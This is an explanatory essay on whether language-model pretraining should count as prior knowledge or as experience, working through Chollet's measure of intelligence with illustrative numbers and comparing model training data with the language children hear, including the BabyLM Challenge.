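# Whether language-model pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience

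## The question and the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it practices predicting the next word across a huge body of writing before anyone gives it a task. Researchers who judge how well such models learn disagree about whether pretraining counts as experience, comparable to years of study, or as prior knowledge, closer to what a child has at birth. If it counts as prior knowledge, the learning to be judged starts only when the model is given a task.

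Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads, according to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*. Suppose someone invents a card game, writes the rules on one page and pastes the page into the prompt of a model trained on that much text, and the model plays a legal, passable game. A ten-year-old reads the same page and does the same. How much did each of them need in order to learn the game?

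If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, a language model that learns from a single page has had one page of experience, say 500 words or 650 tokens. If pretraining counts as experience, the total is 15 trillion tokens plus the page, about 23 billion times as much. The total for a ten-year-old child who reads the page also depends on what counts, and ranges from 500 words to everything the child has ever heard and read. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026), a child needs tens of millions of words to become fluent. The child's total is larger still if it includes what evolution built into the brain.

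Real models come close to this case, though "learns the game" can mean little. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), two small open models played a card game of chance and hidden hands, with the rules in the prompt and a list of legal moves at every turn. The list made it easy to avoid illegal moves. Gemma-4-31B named one 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3-30B never did. Their tactics were poor. The strongest tempo move in the game is to play an Attack card while already owing turns, which passes all those turns, plus two more, to the opponent. Programs trained on the game did this with 31.9% of their attacks. Gemma did it with 3.7% and Qwen with 0.6%, although their prompt stated the rule word for word. Stronger models get far more out of written rules. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the rules of a set of path-drawing puzzles, and it solved all five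 levels they tested in all 40 runs.

### From random weights to a prompt

Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, with about 1.3 tokens per English word. The model converts the tokens into numbers and runs those through a long series of calculations. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are called weights. Models have from millions to over a trillion weights, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). The weights start out random, so the model's output is noise at first.

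Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Over the whole corpus the procedure maximizes

$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers. That is why developers can use so much of it: 11.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, to take one open model that van Duijn and colleagues describe.

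Later training stages also change the weights. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller set of worked examples, such as instructions with good replies. Preference tuning pushes it towards answers that people, or another model used in their place, rate more highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts mathematics problems or writes code, a checking program returns a reward of plus or minus one, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. All these stages finish before a user types anything, so a decision about how to count pretraining also affects how to count them.

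Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It can work directly only with its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, including the prompt and its own output so far. In-context learning means getting better at a task from instructions or examples in that window, with no change to the weights. For example, the page of card-game rules helps the model only in conversations that include it.

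A language model stores far less per token of its pretraining text than per token in its context window. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that what a model retains from training is a "hazy recollection", while the contents of the window are more like working memory. According to Patel, the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights can store about 0.07 bits per token of pretraining text, but it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its window, some 35 million times as much. Much of what is stored may not be useful, so the ratio doesn't directly measure how fast either process learns. It does explain why a model can be vague about a book in its pretraining data and precise about a chapter in its prompt.

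### Where the count starts

A prior is what a learner brings to a task before we start counting what it learns, whether that is knowledge or a tendency to generalize in certain ways. Experience is the information it receives about the task after that. Both definitions depend on when we start counting, but neither specifies the starting point. For a language model, the two obvious starting points are the random initial weights, which make pretraining experience, and the trained weights, which make it a prior.

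The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability of a hypothesis before some data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and the result, after rescaling, is the posterior. The posterior from one batch of data then serves as the prior for the next:

$$P(h \mid D_1, D_2) \propto P(D_2 \mid h, D_1)\, P(h \mid D_1)$$

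Let $D_1$ be the pretraining text, $D_2$ the page of rules, and $h$ a hypothesis about how to play the game. Then $P(h \mid D_1)$ is a posterior if we start counting data from the random initial weights, and a prior if we start from the trained weights. The final belief, $P(h \mid D_1, D_2)$, is the same either way. A neural network at best approximates this calculation, but moving the starting point still changes only how much data we count, not what the model can do. The model's sample efficiency on the card game, meaning the skill it gains from a given amount of data, therefore depends on which starting point we choose.

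*Nothing from Something* (2026) compares two networks the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on problems involving zero. One was pretrained on filtered web text and the other started from random weights. The pretrained network passed 60% accuracy with 64 training examples that contained a zero, and 90% with 1,024. The untrained network also improved a lot but consistently needed more examples. The pretrained network is therefore the more efficient learner if we count only the examples seen after pretraining, but it looks wasteful if we also count the web text it used to save some examples about zero.

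Researchers move the point at which experience starts without much comment. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich write that a language model begins without the prior a child has, and so must extract everything from trillions of tokens. They then train a model on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences that contain no human language, and describe this as equipping the model with a prior. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) likewise refers to the "linguistic experience" of humans, and describes a phase of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining that is meant to supply "useful priors". This usage is consistent if experience starts with the first sentence of real language, but it means that the same kind of weight adjustment on the same kind of network counts as a prior before that point and as experience after it.

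A benchmark can enforce the later starting point by using material that the model is unlikely to have read. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 contexts that experts wrote around invented, altered or obscure material, including new game mechanics. A model solved under 1% of the tasks without the context. With it, GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7%, though stronger models have appeared since that result in February 2026. The low score without the context shows that the missing facts came from the prompt. The ability to use those facts must come mostly from pretraining, though this result can't show that.

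Human beginners also bring earlier learning to a new game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports studies with over 1,000 participants and 121 board games, almost all new to them, and finds that people reason systematically about a game before they have played it. But the games were variations on a familiar type, similar to tic-tac-toe or Connect 4. The ten-year-old with the page of rules has likewise played other card games and spent years learning to read.

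### Two senses of "experience"

"Experience" in the definition above means information received from any source. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, uses the word more narrowly. "You do things, you see what happens, and that's what you learn from," he told Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. An essay by David Silver and Sutton, quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, defines experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. By this definition, neither the 15 trillion tokens of other people's writing nor the page of rules contains experience for the model, but the first hand of cards does.

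Sutton does not accept "prior" as a name for pretraining either. He argues that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, and that a system that only predicts text has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel objected that next-token prediction can be tested by checking whether the prediction matches the actual next token. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is different from how the world responds to it. He made a partial exception for mathematics, because a system there can have the goal of finding a proof.

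Other researchers use the word for both. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tests "learning from experience" in two ways: models play repeated games and consult earlier rounds that they select themselves, or they simply receive solved examples in the prompt. The distinction between receiving and interacting also cuts across the one between training and use:

| | Weights change | Weights stay fixed |
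|---|---|---|
| Information received | Pretraining on text | Reading a page of rules in the prompt |
| Interaction | Reinforcement learning with a checking program | Playing several rounds and using the results |

A model can look much more or less capable depending on which sense is meant. Ning and colleagues normally hide the rules of their puzzles, so the player has to work them out from rejected attempts. Their score compares the number of actions a model took with the number human players took. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 with the rules in the prompt and 59.9 without them, so much of its difficulty lay in finding the rules. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored only 10.1 with the rules and 8.0 without them, so it evidently could not do much with the rules even when it had them. Pretraining may have helped in both conditions, because half of the eight games in this comparison combine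 rule types from a published video game. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tries to block such help by making some of the hidden rules in its 20 game templates conflict with common knowledge about games, so that a player who relies on expectation goes wrong.

In arguments about whether pretraining counts as experience, the word "experience" usually has its wider sense. Only in that sense can the text a model is trained on be compared with the speech a child hears, as two amounts of language received.

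### Four answers, and what depends on them

- Pretraining is experience: the weights start out random, so everything the model reads afterwards belongs in the count.
- Pretraining is a prior: it does for a model roughly what evolution did for people, and learning starts with the prompt, as Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, proposes.
- Pretraining lies between the two, somewhere in the space between human evolution and learning on the spot, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*.
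- The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison, so that someone pricing a training run should charge the reading and someone choosing a model for an unfamiliar job need not.

People do not always choose between the two. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that he did not think pretraining had a human analogue. A little later, he said that it tries to play the role of both childhood and evolution.

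The choice affects what we can conclude about scaling, which means improving models by increasing their size, their training data and the computation used to train them. Nobody disputes that scaling has made models more skilful. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skills. Under that definition, whether scaling has also made models more intelligent depends partly on how pretraining is classified. Suppose a model is trained on ten times as much text as its predecessor and plays cards better. If pretraining is experience, the extra skill may have come entirely from the extra training data, with no gain in efficiency. If pretraining is a prior and the new model needs fewer examples in its prompt to reach the same standard, scaling has produced a more efficient learner.

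Relabelling pretraining does not settle the matter in favour of scaling. Chollet warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors just as they can with unlimited training data, so a model that plays well because its weights already contain most card games has shown little, whether those games count as prior knowledge or experience. Karpathy's account to Patel suggests that the two are hard to separate because pretraining fills a model with knowledge and, in the same process, builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery.

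Amodei granted that the gap in sample efficiency is a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter in practice, because training on a broad enough range of material generalizes to tasks outside it. Patel doubted this and asked why companies spend so much on training environments that teach models to use particular software, such as Slack, if models can already learn on the fly from what is in their context. Amodei replied that Anthropic, at least, builds such environments to get generalization, without trying to cover every skill in advance, and that OpenAI broadened the pretraining text for GPT-2 for the same reason when he worked there.

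## Chollet's measure of intelligence, calculated both ways

Chollet's formula for intelligence has separate terms for prior knowledge and experience, so we can enter pretraining under either term and compare the scores. Pretraining still counts against a model when we treat it as prior knowledge. If the model learned quickly during pretraining, it even scores lower this way than when we treat pretraining as experience.

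Chollet wrote the formula because he thought AI researchers were mistaken to measure skill, which developers can "buy" with enough training data or hand-written rules. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives an extreme case of each. With nearly unlimited training data, a program could play video games at a superhuman level just by looking up the most similar past situation and copying the response. A program with a nearly unlimited supply of hand-written if-then rules could also play at that level, but it would fail if someone changed the game slightly.

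OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 from a huge amount of data. Kevin Lacker points out in *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* that it needed 45,000 years of game time, while professional players spend less than ten years on the game. The system beat human players at first, but they could beat it after a few days of practice.

### The formula

Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a string $s$, written $H(s)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $s$ on a fixed universal computer. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list will print them. Relative complexity, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$, is the length of the shortest program that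 produces $s_1$ given $s_2$ as input. It is close to zero if $s_2$ already contains $s_1$, and close to $H(s_1)$ if $s_2$ doesn't help shorten the program.

Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs a task, such as playing the card game, at a required level of skill. Let $M_0$ be the learning system at the moment the count starts. In somewhat lighter notation than Chollet's, the system's priors for that task are

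$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)}$$

$P$ is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains. If the solution is 100 bits long and a program needs only 20 more bits to produce it from the system, $P$ is 0.8. The information counts toward $P$ even if the system can't use it.

Experience is a sum over the steps of training. At step $t$ the system is in state $M_t$ and receives some data $d_t$:

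$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t) \big]$$

The bracketed term is the number of bits by which the new data reduce the information the system still needs to reach the solution. Data that are irrelevant to the task or repeat what the system has already learned add nothing.

Generalization difficulty, $GD$, is Chollet's estimate of how much the system has to work out for itself. Let $B$ be the shortest program that behaves perfectly in all the training situations. Then

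$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid B, M_0)}{H(S)}$$

Suppose playing the highest card wins every practice hand. The shortest program that wins them all is "play the highest card", and it will lose when other hands come up. $GD$ is the share of the full solution that is still missing when we have both that program and the starting system.

Chollet describes $GD$ as the fraction of the solution that the training-time program *explains*, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. Only the formula fits the rest of the paper, where he writes that a task has zero generalization difficulty if the best training-time program already does well enough in the evaluation.

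Lacker also asked why the shortest program that fits the examples wouldn't be the best description of the task. He guessed that with only three or so examples, a program that stores part of the output may be shorter than one that computes all of it. Chollet's more general reason is that the shortest program for past situations leaves out everything those situations didn't require, including things that future situations will require.

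The whole measure averages over a set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T} \Big[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \Big]$$

$\theta_T$ is the level of skill on task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is a weight for how much the evaluator values that task. $C$ is a curriculum, a sequence of training data that leads to the required skill, and $p_C$ is its probability. For a single task and a single curriculum, with the weight set to 1, the formula reduces to skill × $GD$ / ($P$ + $E$). Robert Lange, in *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, describes the measure as a conversion rate between the information a system has now and its ability to perform well in an uncertain future.

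### What counts as a cost

Every term in the fraction is divided by $H(S)$, so $H(S)$ cancels. The result is the number of bits the system must work out by itself, divided by the number of relevant bits it had or received. The denominator adds priors and experience together, so a bit counts the same whether it is classed as one or the other.

The same bit can count repeatedly toward $E$ but only once toward $P$. $P$ cannot exceed 1, because a system can't contain more than the whole solution, but $E$ has no upper limit. Suppose one rule of the game is worth 5 bits, and a system reads it a hundred times before learning it. The rule is still new to the system at each reading, so it counts as 500 bits of experience. Chollet intended this repeated counting. In his illustration, a fast learner picks up what it needs in the first ten steps of a curriculum, while a slow one takes a hundred. The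 last 90 steps add nothing to the fast learner's experience, but all hundred count for the slow one.

If a system kept every relevant bit the first time it received it, the sum would count each bit only once. The state after each step would be the starting point of the next, so successive terms would cancel and $P + E$ could not exceed 1. Any amount above 1 therefore comes from information that the system received but did not keep.

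A token count therefore doesn't measure $E$. The 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 include recipes, court judgments and football reports, most of which contain nothing about how to play a new card game. The pretraining text is 23 billion times as long as a page of rules, but the ratio of $E$ between them could be far smaller, and nobody has measured it.

Prior knowledge also reduces the numerator. If the starting system contains 80% of the solution, at most 20% can be missing once we add the training-time program, so $GD$ cannot exceed $1 - P$ (give or take a small constant). A system that contains the complete solution has a $GD$ of zero and scores zero on that task, however well it performs.

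### The card game with invented numbers

Suppose the shortest program that plays the card game well is 100 bits long. All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real program would be longer. The model reads the page of rules and plays at the required level, so its skill is 1.

If we start counting at the trained weights, pretraining is prior knowledge. The weights already contain 80 of the 100 bits, including what a turn is and why a player might hold a card back, so the prior knowledge term $P$ is 0.8. The model immediately learns the other 20 bits from the page, so the experience term $E$ is 0.2. If 10 bits are unexplained, the generalization difficulty $GD$ is 0.1, and the score is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.1.

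The calculation can also start at the random weights. The network's design and its training algorithm contain perhaps 5 bits that help with the game, so $P$ = 0.05. The pretraining text and the page both count as experience. $GD$ rises to 0.3 because the starting system contributes much less. The result now depends on how the model learned during pretraining. A slow learner might have received 4,000 relevant bits before retaining the missing 95, which makes $E$ = 40, while a learner that retained everything would have needed only those 95 bits.

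| Count starts at | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random weights, slow learner | 0.05 | 40 | 0.3 | about 0.0075 |
| Random weights, fast learner | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the slow learner, calling pretraining a prior raises the score about thirteenfold. Repetition no longer lowers the score, because $P$ depends on what the weights contain, not on how long they took to train. For the fast learner, the same relabelling cuts the score to a third. This learner had no repetition to discount, and $P + E$ is 1 either way, so the score falls only because the task now looks easier. Even with $GD$ at its ceiling of 0.2, the trained-weights score would still be below 0.3.

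Both starting points give the same result, 0.1, when $E$ is 2.95, which means the model has received each of its missing bits about three times. $E$ is probably much higher in real pretraining, since each batch of text changes the weights only slightly, but this is a guess because nobody can compute $E$.

The two learners could also end up with identical weights. If the calculation starts from those weights, both score 0.1, although one learned some forty times as efficiently as the other, so the score leaves out how efficient pretraining was. If it starts from the random weights instead, with $E$ at 40, the 20 bits on the page barely change the total. A model that was very bad at learning from prompts could then score nearly as well as one that was good at it, provided it eventually reached the required skill.

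### Where Chollet leaves the starting point open

The formula needs an $M_0$, but Chollet's 2019 paper does not say what it should be for a language model. Prompting a model to do a new task was still a novelty at the time.

Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is a training algorithm for games, and the skill program is the finished network that plays one particular game. That example suggests starting the calculation at the random weights. In another, the intelligent system is a program that looks at a puzzle and writes a second program to solve it, and the second program is the skill program. A language model fits the description of the skill program in the first example, because a training algorithm produced it. It also fits the description of the intelligent system in the second, because it reads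 the rules of a game and works out how to play. Choosing a starting point therefore also means choosing whether to evaluate the training process or the model it produced.

Chollet makes the simplifying assumption that a system begins each task blank apart from its built-in priors, which leaves open whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge or experience. He mentions an extension to lifelong learning but does not work it out. Pretraining fits neither category well, because nobody designed what the model learns from it piece by piece, as a programmer builds in rules, and the model does not repeat it for each task.

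Knowing English helps a model read the rules of any game. Under this assumption, if the scope contains a thousand games, the model's English is counted in the denominator a thousand times, whether as a prior or as experience, even though the model learned English only once. A lifelong version of the measure could divide a single count of English among all the tasks, which would favour general knowledge over knowledge of a single game.

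People who use Chollet's definition have had to decide for themselves how to count pretraining. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer from puzzles, adopts his sense of skill acquisition. It counts only a puzzle's demonstrations as experience and explicitly excludes longer-term training. Experience is therefore counted from the trained weights onward, which suits a study of what models do with a new puzzle.

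*Continual-ARC* (2026) partly implements the lifelong version by giving learners a stream of puzzles and comparing each learner with a copy that starts afresh. In its early results, one learner saved 0.35 of what the paper calls the learnable budget on a stream of harder puzzles, but nothing on a held-out test. The savings came from puzzles the learner was already somewhat familiar with, and a measure that resets the learner before each task would not count them.

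### Objections and replies

Lacker mainly complains that generalization difficulty seems "completely uncalculateable", because it depends on the shortest of all possible solutions. He is right, and the mathematician Yuri Gurevich goes further in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), noting that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of $H$. If one did, subtracting that distance would give a computable lower bound on $H$. Every computable lower bound on $H$ stays below some fixed number, so $H$ would have a maximum too, but $H$ is unbounded.

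Gurevich also found that $GD$ depends on the programming language. Complexities in two universal languages differ by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but the constant can be large enough to change a ratio greatly. In his example, the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, so $GD$ is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the same fraction is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. One could build such a language by requiring every program to start with a million-bit password.

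In the card game, this nearly erases the threefold gap between the score from the trained weights and the fast learner's score from the random weights. In the password language, the 10 unexplained bits become 1,000,010. The denominator stays at 100 bits, because priors and experience are differences between complexities and the password cancels out. The score from the trained weights rises from 0.1 to 10,000.1, and the fast learner's score rises from 0.3 to 10,000.3. The slow learner still comes last, with about 250.

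A sensible choice of language avoids this, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a language with very little built into it. He sees algorithmic information theory as motivation for the approach and doesn't think the approach depends on it. Chollet similarly presented his definitions mainly as a change of perspective on how to evaluate AI. He conceded that his own test did not quantify generalization difficulty, but hoped to estimate it from how well people did on each puzzle.

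Program length can still be useful in practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest of the puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, used it to check whether two games were really different. If a single program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Nothing so simple works for the priors in a language model, but a prompt can provide a rough limit. If a short prompt is enough to make the model play well, the information it lacked was probably not much longer than the prompt.

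Another objection is that the evaluator chooses which tasks are in the scope and how to weight them, and Lange notes that both choices are subjective. The choice of tasks affects the argument over pretraining because a scope full of tasks that resemble web text will give a language model high priors and low generalization difficulty, while a scope of invented games will do the opposite.

In Chollet's view, all known intelligence is specialized, including human intelligence, so he accepts that a score is meaningless unless we specify which tasks it covers. He recommends tasks of the kind humans face. Lacker, who puts little faith in definitions of intelligence, gives a good argument for this. If we measured physical fitness by average performance at random places in the solar system, every human would score zero.

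Someone who wants a working system may not care whether its skill was learned or built in, so there needs to be a reason to count priors against it. In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet what good intelligence is if brute force can produce whatever seems to require it. *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* records Chollet's reply that brute force would be enough if life were a "static distribution", with the same kinds of situation always recurring. Because the world changes, nobody can prepare a system for everything, and a measure that ignored priors would give full marks to a system that had merely been prepared for the test. This is a good reason to count knowledge that bears on the test against a system. It is less clearly a reason to count general knowledge as heavily, because general knowledge remains useful when the world changes.

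Lacker doubts that "prior" is a useful notion. He calls it an awkward summary of what someone believes, and doesn't think the human mind works with priors. This is a fair criticism of priors as probabilities, but it applies less to Chollet's $P$, which doesn't require a system to have beliefs, only to contain information that would shorten the solution.

When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, about the definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. He thinks it is hard to argue that any model fits intelligence as people normally use the word. ARC Prize, the organization that runs Chollet's tests, defines artificial general intelligence more narrowly, as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Human learning efficiency is a real-world phenomenon, but it also depends on where one starts counting experience,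 so comparing a system with humans raises the same problem.

### What Chollet has since said about pretraining

Chollet has not said whether pretraining is a prior or experience, but he has discussed related questions several times. He told Patel that adding data and size to a language model raises its skill and usefulness without increasing its intelligence "one bit". He added that people are born with "extremely little knowledge" and a great ability to learn. On that view, it would be strange to treat a model trained on web text and a newborn as equivalent starting points.

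Patel then asked why bigger models are more sample efficient. Chollet answered that they have more reusable building blocks, which help as long as the new material resembles what they have already learned. In the formula, these building blocks count as relevant information in the starting system. They reduce the $E$ a model needs for its next task and raise its $P$, and if the model absorbs everything the first time, the two changes cancel exactly. Chollet can therefore accept that large models learn faster from new data and still deny that they are more intelligent.

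Chollet was less consistent about which priors he would allow. He said he would like to see a language-model-type system score 80% on his puzzles after training only on material related to core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, number and space that small children have. Patel began to object that children, too, are trained on what is in their genes. Chollet then rephrased his condition, saying that the training information should not explicitly try to anticipate the test.

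The first version disqualifies ordinary pretraining, while the second allows it and excludes only practice material made for the test. The 2019 formula matches neither, because $P$ counts relevant information regardless of why it was included. A sentence about symmetry adds as much to $P$ in a geometry textbook as in a study guide written for the puzzles.

*Deep Learning with Python* counts prior knowledge and experience together. In it, Chollet describes intelligence as the ratio between the new situations a system can handle and the relevant information it has, "past experience or innate prior knowledge". To measure it, he suggests fixing the information available to a system and testing it on tasks that differ enough from that information. If two systems have had the same pretraining and the same prompt, we can compare them without classifying the pretraining or the prompt as prior knowledge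 or experience. The method can't be used to compare a model with a child, because nobody can give them the same information.

The textbook also divides intelligence into two abilities: acquiring reusable abstractions from data, and recombining them on the fly to handle something new. A language model does the first mostly in pretraining and the second after the prompt arrives, so each starting point captures one of them. Chollet criticized classic deep learning for needing many orders of magnitude more data than humans to form its abstractions, and for being unable to recombine them once training was over. The first criticism treats training data as experience. He thinks systems began to overcome the second problem in 2024, when they started to search or adjust their weights while working on a test problem. He has not withdrawn the first criticism, and in his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*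 (2025) he said that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalization.

More recently, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that knowledge and reasoning are entangled in AI systems, which reason reliably only where the pretraining text covers the subject well enough and something can check the answers. They argue that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. This contrast may be too sharp, since Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory to work from after Patel pointed out that people spend years drilling algebra before they can do calculus. But if Chollet is even partly right about models, their $P$ matters more than the formula suggests, because it affects how well they can reason as well as how much they still have to learn.

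Chollet and his co-authors call for methods that separate the two. For now, the cleanest separation comes from systems with no pretraining. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is a network of 76,000 weights that starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original 2019 set, far fewer than the best language models now do. Its design still counts towards $P$, but it has no pretraining to classify, so measuring from the random weights is the same as measuring from the arrival of the task.

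## How much language a child hears and how much a model reads

The main argument for counting pretraining as experience comes from comparing models with children. A child hears people talk for a few years and ends up speaking their language, while a model starts from random weights, reads a huge amount of text and ends up writing. If these are the same kind of learning, we can compare how much language each needs, and the model needs vastly more.

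### What children hear

Researchers usually say that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The figure comes from a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, who used software to analyse all-day recordings of young children's surroundings. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) takes from that study a rate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech that the child only overhears. Over 13 years, that is 26 to 91 million words.

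Multiplying a yearly rate by 13 is crude, partly because audio recordings miss silent reading. A child who reads for an hour a day at 150 words a minute takes in another 3 million words a year, which could nearly double a low total but wouldn't increase it tenfold.

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) cites three other studies. Deb Roy, an MIT professor, recorded his home while his son was between 9 and 24 months old. The boy heard or spoke about 8 million words in those 15 months, or 6.4 million a year. The recordings are unusually dense, but they cover one child in a highly educated family. Betty Hart and Todd Risley (1995) observed 42 American families for about an hour a month. Scaled up to a year, their counts give around 3 million words for children in poorer families.

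The third study, by Cristia and colleagues (2019), measured how the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, divide up their time, so its result is in minutes rather than words. Tsimane adults spend about a fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. Linzen remarks that if language software learned as efficiently as Tsimane children, far fewer languages would count as short of data.

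It isn't clear whether the total for a child's language input should include overheard speech. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children learning English learn little from it. But Tsimane children learn to talk with very little speech addressed to them, so presumably they learn something from what they overhear.

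### From three to six orders of magnitude

At 1.3 tokens per word, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 are about 11.5 trillion words. Dividing by 100 million gives a ratio of about 115,000 to 1, or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, while *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts it at five to six. The disagreement is mostly about which model and which child to compare:

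| Model | Words in its training text | Ratio to 100 million words (age 13, high estimate) | Ratio to 10 million words (age 5, low estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion | 33 | 330 |
| T5 (2019) | 130 billion | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | about 1.5 trillion | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 11.5 trillion | 115,000 | 1,150,000 |

Training sets grew about 3,500-fold between the first row and the last, while the estimates for children did not change, so older sources will give a smaller gap between models and children.

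The child's age accounts for another factor of ten. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process syntax like adults by the age of five. On that evidence, a count of the words children hear while learning grammar should stop at that age. They estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words. That looks too high, since Gilkerson's lowest and highest rates give totals of 10 million and 35 million.

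In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) warns that these ratios are accurate only to an order of magnitude because web text is not speech to children, which seems right. Saldaña Ulloa also thinks that Chollet's definition of intelligence makes the gap a difference in kind. That doesn't follow, because in Chollet's formula more experience only lowers a score gradually.

### Linzen's complaint about leaderboards

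When Linzen wrote in 2020, the gap between a model's language input and a child's was only a factor of thousands, but researchers usually ignored it. They would pretrain a network on as much text as they could get, fine-tune it on examples of some task, and test it on further examples from the same source. Linzen named this "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" (PAID) evaluation. Leaderboards such as SuperGLUE, which averages scores on several language-understanding tasks, ranked models without accounting for how much text each was pretrained on.

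Google's T5 then led SuperGLUE with 88.9%, just under the 89.8% scored by untrained human annotators and more than 20 points above BERT's score from a few months earlier. The two networks have similar designs and training objectives. They differ mainly in scale, including the amount of text they read, which was 130 billion words for T5 and 3.3 billion for BERT. A network that scored 75% after reading 50 million words would have been an extraordinary learner, but it would have ranked well below T5.

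Linzen accepts that such a ranking is useful to engineers who want to use a finished model in a larger system, but worries that the winning designs might work well only with far more text than a person encounters. In that case, refining them would not bring researchers closer to a system that learns as people do.

Fine-tuning adds more experience. Before the test, a model is trained on up to hundreds of thousands of examples written in the same way as the test questions, while the human annotators have only their general knowledge of the language. The examples contain accidental clues. People asked to write a sentence that contradicts another often just insert "not", so models learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains a negation. BERT did well on one such test, yet it was likely to infer from "the detective followed the suspect" that the suspect followed the detective.

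Linzen proposed that all models on a leaderboard pretrain on the same corpus, with further leaderboards for smaller and smaller portions of it, some below 100 million words. Experts would write controlled test sentences that a model can't get right through shortcuts, and nobody would fine-tune on the test's own material. Models would have to learn several languages separately, since children don't need to learn English before another language. This accounts for pretraining by holding it constant, much as Chollet later suggested in his textbook. It allows a fair comparison between two networks, but it can't show what a child's brain contributes beyond the words the child hears.

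### The BabyLM Challenge

Linzen helps organize the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that has put much of this into practice since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the "Strict" track or 10 million in the "Strict-Small" track. A child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years.

The text only partly resembles what a child hears. In the first official corpus, 56% of the words were transcribed or scripted speech, more than half of it from film subtitles, and only about 5% of the corpus came from conversations with children. Such conversations make up 28% of the 2026 version. Entrants may also use their own text.

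In the first two years of the BabyLM challenge, entrants could go through the text as often as they liked. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, made more than 450 passes through its 100 million words, and so processed some 45 billion words. For the smaller track it made over 2,000 passes. Since 2025 the rules have limited entries to about ten passes. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that hundreds of repetitions are implausible as child development and favour groups with more computing power.

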